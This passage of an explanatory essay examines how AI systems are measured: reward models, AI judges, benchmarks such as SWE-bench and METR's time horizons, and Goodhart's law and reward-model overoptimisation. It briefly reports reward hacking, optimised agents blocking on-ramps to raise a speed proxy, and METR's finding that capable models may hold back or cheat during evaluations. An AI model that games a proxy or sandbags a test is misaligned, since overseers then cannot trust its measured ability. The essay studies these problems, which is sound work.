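Models A and B are always wrong by 1°, so any average of the size of their errors is the same for both. But when the temperature rises by 20°, A shows a rise of 18° and B a rise of 22°. Someone who used A for one decade and B for the next could mistake the change of model for a change in the climate.

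Žliobaitė concludes that such a disagreement between models leaves the measurement ill-defined and does not show which model is wrong. That seems too strong for temperature, because the station had a thermometer against which anyone can check both models. Her study also covers just two models, with sensors she selected for the demonstration. The conclusion is more worrying for quantities that have no independent instrument.

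Helpfulness is such a quantity, though she did not test reward models, so applying her idea to them is an inference. Two reward models could agree equally often with a set of human choices and still diverge as replies get longer or more cautious. A developer could check for this by training several reward models from different starting points and plotting their disagreements against reply length, topic and tone.

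Some results from Malik and colleagues point to the same conclusion. They tested more than 100 scoring systems on 1,865 prompts, mostly by checking whether each system scored the one correct reply above three incorrect ones. The reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and the language model Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, both averaged 76.5 per cent, but Claude was 8.6 points better at spotting factual errors and INF-ORM was 6.9 points better on safety. This shows how an average can hide a difference in what two instruments detect, though it does not test stability, because the two are different kinds of system. Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model works much better in RLHF if it was built from the same base model as the chatbot it trains, so the reward model with the highest test score may be the wrong one to use.

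One test of reward models checks for unwarranted preferences among correct answers. "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is four times as large as the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would do more to make a chatbot say "red" than to stop it saying "brown". To do well on this part of the test, a reward model has to keep the difference between right and wrong answers larger than the differences among the right ones.

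### Written rubrics and AI judges

Developers can make more of the theory explicit by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a reply. They can also replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better reply or gives each a score. Developers often use both, because an AI judge needs instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete criteria with examples in place of words like "helpful". A rubric for medical answers might give three points for a correct dose, two for a warning about side effects and one for plain language. Raters can then disagree about something specific. If two raters agree that one reply has the right dose and no warning, but disagree about which reply is better overall, they disagree about the weights, which nobody could tell from a single click on A or B.

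Choosing the rubric's weights is still a value judgement, as it was for the ministry that compared two towns. Anything the writer forgot is missing from the rubric, and the judge still has to decide whether a vague sentence about "possible discomfort" counts as a warning. The more a criterion relies on words like "appropriate" or "clear", the more the measurement depends on the judge.

RewardBench 2 contains different kinds of criteria. Its developers could use a short program to check whether a reply avoided the letter "u". For safety, they had the language model GPT-4o judge replies using rubrics for different kinds of request, and people then checked every example. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each reply separately, and after spot checks the developers kept only the labels on which both models agreed.

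Judges can fail to apply a criterion even when it is explicit. The prompts with precise instructions, such as the one about the letter "u", stated exactly what a good reply had to do, but they were the hardest part of the test for the leading systems of mid-2025. The best reward model overall scored 66 per cent on them, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge 62 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 only 42 per cent, where random choice would have scored 25 per cent. Newer models may well do better. Neither kind of scorer was better at everything, since Gemini scored 90 per cent on mathematics and that reward model 78 per cent.

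AI judges supplied the labels for the factual part of the test, which makes that part a weaker check on AI judges. If language models tend to make the same factual error, the two that produced the labels could both make it, and a third that made it too would be marked correct.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. The intended levels correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, so they predicted the ratings fairly well but left much of the variation unexplained. The correlation would probably have been higher if the dataset had contained more of the obvious cases at either end.

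AI judges also change what the consistency tests can reveal. With its randomness switched off, a judge should give the same reply the same score, so repeating an item doesn't test whether the score is valid. Reordering the replies is more informative, because AI judges can favour a reply for its position, as well as for its length. A single judge applies one reading of "helpful" to every reply, so developers lose the disagreement between raters that might have warned them the word has several meanings.

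Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Ghafouri and colleagues object that agreement is meaningless if the people had no real preferences. But no judge can reliably predict answers that people chose at random, so a high rate of agreement shows that the answers followed some pattern. The pattern may be a shared view of what makes a reply good, or a shared reaction to alarming words. A developer can find out which by rewording the items without changing their meaning and checking whether the people's and the judge's scores change together.

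## Benchmarks and automatic tests as objectives

For some tasks, developers can score answers without human raters or AI judges. A short program can check whether a sum comes to 42 or whether a piece of code returns the right output. It costs very little to run and usually gives the same result every time. Developers use such programs to compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. They also use these programs to supply rewards during training.

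"Benchmark" once meant a program that people ran on several computers to decide which one to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the term's use for comparing algorithms to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored work on speech recognition and machine translation. Every competitor received the same training data, and a referee scored the programs they submitted.

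### How a test becomes an objective

A benchmark becomes an objective when developers use its scores to decide which models to keep. For example, a company might train ten versions of a model on different mixtures of data, keep the one with the best score on a coding benchmark, train ten variations of it, and repeat. Even if the benchmark's problems never appear in the training data, each round of selection pushes the score up, much as training would. Academic researchers are under similar pressure. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), they justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score.

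Training can also use the checks directly, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each program that passed and −0.25 for each one that failed. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the two that passed and less likely to write ones like the six that failed. The two that passed both get +0.75 even if one is clear and the other is unreadable.

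A reward for passing tests measures whether software is good only under several assumptions. One is that the tests cover every kind of input that matters. A sorting function that drops repeated numbers will pass a test on the list 3, 1, 2 but lose data on a list with two equal numbers. Another assumption is that only behaviour matters, so nobody will need to read the code, extend it or look up how it works.

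The tests also have to distinguish doing the task from not doing it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a customer's request and the test checks only the final bookings, which are the same whether the agent refuses or does nothing.

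### When people review code that passes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with human review of the same code. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried each issue without seeing the tests the human authors had written.

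Its code passed those tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none could have been merged into a project's code without changes.

| Problem found in review | The 4 submissions that passed the tests | The 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
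| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 50% | 64% |

The tests were informative about the first row, which is what they were written to check. The other problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four submissions that passed. Four is a tiny sample, and these two projects have stricter standards than most software.

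The larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues with tests. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers' judgement is an instrument too, so METR checked it. It slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects really had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes they accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. Even after this correction, acceptance was 24 points below the rate at which the models passed the tests, and about half of the changes that passed would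 not have been merged. Without the correction the gap was 35 points. (Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good code from models as often as good code from people.)

The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. Passing the tests therefore seems close to necessary for acceptance but far from sufficient. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included. METR does not conclude that models are unable to write acceptable code, because these models had only one attempt, while human developers can normally revise a change after review. Newer models may also do better.

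### From a score to a conclusion

Someone who reads that a model scored 60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified might conclude that it can resolve 60 per cent of real issues. That conclusion needs the further assumption that maintainers accept whatever passes the tests, and METR's maintainers did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general point in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and". The scores support the inference only when combined with the assumptions.

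The simplest inference is from the problems in the test to new problems of the same kind. If a model f gives the answer f(x) to a problem x with the recorded answer y, and ℓ measures the error, its average error on n test problems is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The researcher wants to know R(f), the expected error over the whole population of problems. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the model is independent of the test problems and those problems are a large enough random sample from that population, but stronger conclusions need further assumptions.

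| Inference | What it concludes | What it also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score will hold for new problems of the same kind | The test problems are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous |
| Extrapolation | The score will hold on other benchmarks for the task | Results are stable across datasets and informative across scoring rules |
| Conceptualisation | The score describes the task itself | The problems, data and scoring rule capture what the task means |
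| Predictability | Nobody could do much better | The models are varied, the data plentiful and the relevant facts recorded |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting serves their goals, is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's argument-based account of validity into four steps. A researcher states the inference she wants to draw, lists the conditions it requires, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

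### The four steps applied to ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, an annual contest tested how well programs could sort images into 1,000 classes, and the best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent that year to 3.57 per cent in 2015. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which helped start the current era of AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the inference that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification in general.

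This requires the conditions for generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation to hold. It is doubtful that the test images are independent of the models' designs, because researchers reused the same images for years and could adapt their designs to earlier results. To check, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to collect new images in the same way as the originals. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, although adaptation to the old images should have made it larger. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the images.

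Simon Kornblith and colleagues also found that 16 models ranked in almost the same order on other image-classification tasks as on ImageNet. But error rates changed a lot, and small corruptions of an image could make performance collapse.

Most of the evidence for conceptualisation comes from thinking about what "image classification" means. ImageNet covers a wide range of everyday things, but the organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. Each image has one label, although perhaps a fifth of the images could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the contest let a model make five guesses and counted it right if any matched the label. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would get full marks.

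The last step is to narrow what we infer from ImageNet scores. They support claims about which of two models classifies images more accurately, but not about how often a model will misclassify images in general. Like a thermoscope, ImageNet gives an ordering without a scale, which is enough to track whether engineers are making progress.

Rankings of models are sometimes less reliable than their scores. In 2017 sociologists ran a contest to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, from a long-running survey of their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.19 for grades and 0.23 for material hardship. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came first for grades more than half the time. The ranking was therefore unreliable, but it was clear that every model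 predicted poorly. This doesn't show that nobody could predict such outcomes, because the survey had nearly 13,000 variables for only 4,242 families and left out things that mattered, such as one girl's support from people outside her immediate family.

### How often language benchmarks define what they measure

ImageNet had a fairly clear task, but benchmarks for language models are often said to measure something broader, such as reasoning or safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers justify such claims. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445.

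One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. A second reviewer sorted the answers into simpler categories, and the first checked the result. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.524, which corresponds to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76 per cent of the time. The percentages below therefore depend noticeably on who read the papers.

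Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they measured. Reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of these definitions to be contested, so only about 41 per cent of papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave evidence of construct validity, but the standard was low, since an argument that the design captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

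A benchmark can be useful without a definition of what it measures, but then nobody can tell when it has failed. The choice of questions causes more specific problems. Some benchmarks use questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

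### Measuring ability in human time

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work rather than in vague terms like "reasoning". A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The figure does not measure how long the model works.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the version of the method that METR used until May 2026. It has 228 tasks related to software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. About four engineers attempted a typical task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two succeeded, in two hours and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task. METR then ran each model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve relating its probability of success, p, to the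 human time t in minutes:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t.

At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same curve predicts a 37 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a task of about six minutes. Whether the 50 or the 80 per cent horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that even the shorter figures are easy to overinterpret, because METR's tasks differ systematically from real work.

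Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

These figures depend on human times, which are uncertain. For 29 per cent of the older tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure instead. The average also excluded engineers who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between engineers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

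The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis. This is largely because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

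The method also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for models as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Outside that range, human time predicted difficulty well on these software tasks. When METR applied the same approach to questions about videos, it found only a weak connection between human time and models' success.

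### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

When a model passes nearly every task, the curve is poorly constrained, because the task length at which the model would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally, because there were few very long tasks and their human completion times were more often guesses.

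Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Human completion times also become a less useful yardstick once models outperform the people who set them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

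A test of ability also assumes that the model performs as well as it can and does not cheat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that capable models may hold back during an evaluation. METR has improved the automatic monitors it uses to detect both holding back and cheating.

Finally, much valuable work has no answer that a program can check. METR's November update included some such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure does not show that progress.

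Tasks that a program can score are also the easiest to train on. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that other kinds of work might not show the same acceleration. If benchmarks consist mainly of such tasks, they oversample the work that models have been trained on most.

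### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader than METR's curve because it combines many benchmarks. Both use item response theory. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

In a simplified example, model A answers 50 per cent of the questions on a mathematics benchmark correctly and model B answers 73 per cent. Under the Rasch model, this puts B one unit above A. On a coding benchmark that A never took, B scores 50 per cent and model C 73 per cent, which puts C one unit above B and therefore two above A. The comparison between A and C is valid if both benchmarks draw on the same ability. If B is much better at mathematics than at coding, C may be no better than A at writing code.

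Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can include many benchmarks in this index because it does not tie the index to anything outside them, but that its units are harder to interpret than those of the time horizon. "Ten points higher" means less to most people than "tasks that take a day instead of an hour". The index also does not need to assume that human time determines difficulty. The two approaches may be more similar than they look. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, and rescaled the result, it almost coincided with METR's published horizons.

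Neither measure guarantees that equal steps are equal gains in ability, which was Michell's complaint about intelligence tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. On a benchmark for making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0 to 1 per cent could matter more than all the later gains. Lewis accepts that a higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better, so questions about whether progress is accelerating have no clear answer. That seems right for "capability" in general, but it applies less to the claim that the 50 per cent horizon on a given set of tasks doubled in under four months, because that claim is about hours.

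A top rank also does not mean a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, horizons inferred from the index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found in its own. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the tasks, the scoring and the conversion all differ, but it is too large to ignore when using a benchmark to forecast what models will do in an office.

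### Where benchmarks work well

Before researchers shared benchmarks, they often could not compare their results. In the early 1990s, few developers of face recognition programs reported results on a common set of images, so a buyer could not tell whose program was better. Raji and colleagues object strongly to benchmarks of "general" ability but do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The early contests had narrow, practical goals, such as transcribing speech, and the question was whether the test reflected the work the system would do.

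Protein structure prediction is the best modern example of a benchmark that closely matched its goal, leaving few extra assumptions to get wrong. Biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins, and a long-running contest called CASP tests how accurately methods predict them. AlphaFold 2 far outperformed earlier methods in the contest, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The other strong argument for benchmarks is that most are public, so outsiders can reproduce and verify results, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. Outsiders can also find faults in the benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian discovered the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's public data, and METR could ask maintainers to review code that had passed SWE-bench's tests because the code and the tests were available. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine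 its users' thumbs-up ratings in this way.

Published test problems can end up in training data, and then the model is no longer independent of the test. Keeping the problems private avoids this but makes the score harder for outsiders to check.

The defence is strongest when someone compares models on the same problems, under the same conditions, for work much like those problems. A software company choosing between two models can reasonably prefer the one that passes more tests on code like its own, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce. But the company can't work out from the pass rate how many reviewers it still needs. To find that out, it would have to ask its reviewers to read some of the code.

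## What happens when a metric is optimised

A child who wants a day off school can hold a thermometer against a lamp until it reads 39 °C. The thermometer works and the nurse reads it correctly, but she wrongly infers a fever because she assumes that the bulb is as warm as the child's body. That assumption is safe as long as nobody gains from a high reading.

The same thing can happen when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer reads a chatbot's replies and finds that the longer ones usually contain more information. Word count is a reasonable way to pick the informative replies in that collection. But if the developer rewards the chatbot for long replies, it may learn to repeat itself, which raises the word count without adding information. The link between length and information held for the replies the developer read, but it may not hold for the different replies that training produces.

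In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The later wording is too broad, since some measures work well as targets, and it doesn't explain why others fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

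### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart occurs when people select on a score that contains error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. To see the size of the effect, write a candidate's score as

M = V + Z,

where V is the value the selector cares about and Z is an error independent of it. Suppose that V and Z both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. On average, half of a high score then comes from value and half from luck:

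E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)) = m / 2.

A score of 3 therefore implies an expected value of 1.5. The error averages zero over all candidates but is positive on average among those with high scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this effect, but it does little damage when errors are normally distributed. A selector who knows the two variances can correct for the effect by halving every score. Halving doesn't change the order, so the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice.

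Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose the error is almost always zero, but in one case in a thousand a clerk's slip adds 100 to the score. A score of 3 then implies a value of 3, while a score of 100 implies a value of 0, the average. Someone who picks the top score from a very large pool will pick a slip. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how the probability of very large errors declines with their size.

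Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a metric leads to cases unlike those in which people observed its relation to the goal. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An engineer who predicts damage from the gauge will then underestimate it in the worst storms. Such errors can arise because the relation itself changes at the extreme or because people fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases.

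Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link with the goal. A power company may accurately measure and understand the wind in each part of a valley, but if it fills the windiest part with windmills, they slow the wind and the old measurements no longer describe the site. A teacher who raises a pupil's marks breaks the link more directly, because the pupil has learned nothing.

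Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. According to a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. As a result, the numbers of dead and live cobras both rose.

### Why omitted features fall to their lowest values

A metric can also fail because it leaves out something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of features, and true utility rises with each. Every feature uses resources, and a limit on total resources restricts how much of everything the world can contain. Each feature also has a lower bound. An AI system receives a proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores the rest. It then changes the world, step by step, towards the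 state with the highest proxy value that the resource limit allows.

If the process converges, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose the system has reached the highest possible proxy value while some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly frees resources without changing the proxy. The system can use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum. The argument doesn't require the system to aim to reduce the omitted feature, only that the feature uses resources.

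In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a platform's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with a made-up starting point and lower bounds of 0.

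| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises with it only at first. A designer who checked midway would find that the proxy was working.

The theorem alone doesn't prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted features might matter very little. They therefore add a condition called compactness. For every level of utility, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, must include its own boundary and not extend to infinity. Roughly, this means that changing the world further and further in one direction must eventually lead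 to states that either exceed the resource limit or are bad. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

### When the final state is worse than the first

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses the term "proxy failure" for cases in which maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and illustrates it with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the affordable states satisfy

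2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Maximising the proxy drives y to 0. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. True utility is highest when the resources are divided equally, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10.

| State | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Highest true utility | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

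Someone who starts at (3, 3) loses about 1.75 by maximising the proxy, and someone who starts at (2, 2) gains about 0.25. Both end up about 2.4 below the best they could have done. Neth calls the shortfall from the starting point "actual proxy loss" and the shortfall from the best achievable state "ideal proxy loss".

The compactness condition holds in this example whatever the starting point, so it can't explain why one starting point leads to harm and the other doesn't. The proof that utility falls below any given level needs a low enough lower bound, but beauty can't fall below 0 here. Neth argues that the condition is too weak in this respect.

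Neth also argues that the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state has at least that much utility, and without lower bounds on the attributes, the set of feasible states is unbounded and so not compact. But proxy failure doesn't require utility to fall without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Maximising happiness still sacrifices beauty and still makes things worse for someone who starts at (3, 3), although compactness now fails.

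He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. The state with the highest proxy value then cannot be the best one. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than at the start. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

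Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem shows that the omitted features end up at their lower bounds and the condition states that this outcome is worse than the present. But it replaces a very hard question with a more manageable one. Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications and leaves out their significance. Nobody has a formula for research success, yet the department's members can judge whether a flood of trivial papers would be worse than what they publish today. The condition requires only that they can rank states from better to worse, without the equal units that Michell found missing in psychological tests.

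The model has no strategic opponents, and it describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly things go wrong on the way. (Neth's remedies, such as stopping when things get worse, are a separate matter.)

### Overoptimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of that path in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

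One way to optimise is to write n replies and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. For both, the researchers tracked how far the distribution of replies had moved from the original, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the best of n replies it equals

ln n − (n − 1) / n,

which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

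R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. By the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it began. The proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

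Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though below about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. Penalising movement away from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping early.

Ordinary error can't explain why the gold score falls. If the errors were normally distributed, as in the calculation where 3 became 1.5, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They also note that the experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it doesn't capture cases in which the people who provide labels misjudge what they want.

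The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much more optimisation a developer can afford after collecting more comparisons. In their account, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

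√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Collecting more data raises this ceiling very slowly. The researchers increased the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(ln M) by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

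### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive as they usually do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as normal driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes measures that were never related to the goal, and it gives a definite threshold for failure.

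In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. Optimising the proxy led the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramps didn't move. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between average speed and commuting time came from traffic where this didn't happen.

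The researchers found the same pattern in other simulations. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better and each row has its own unit.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
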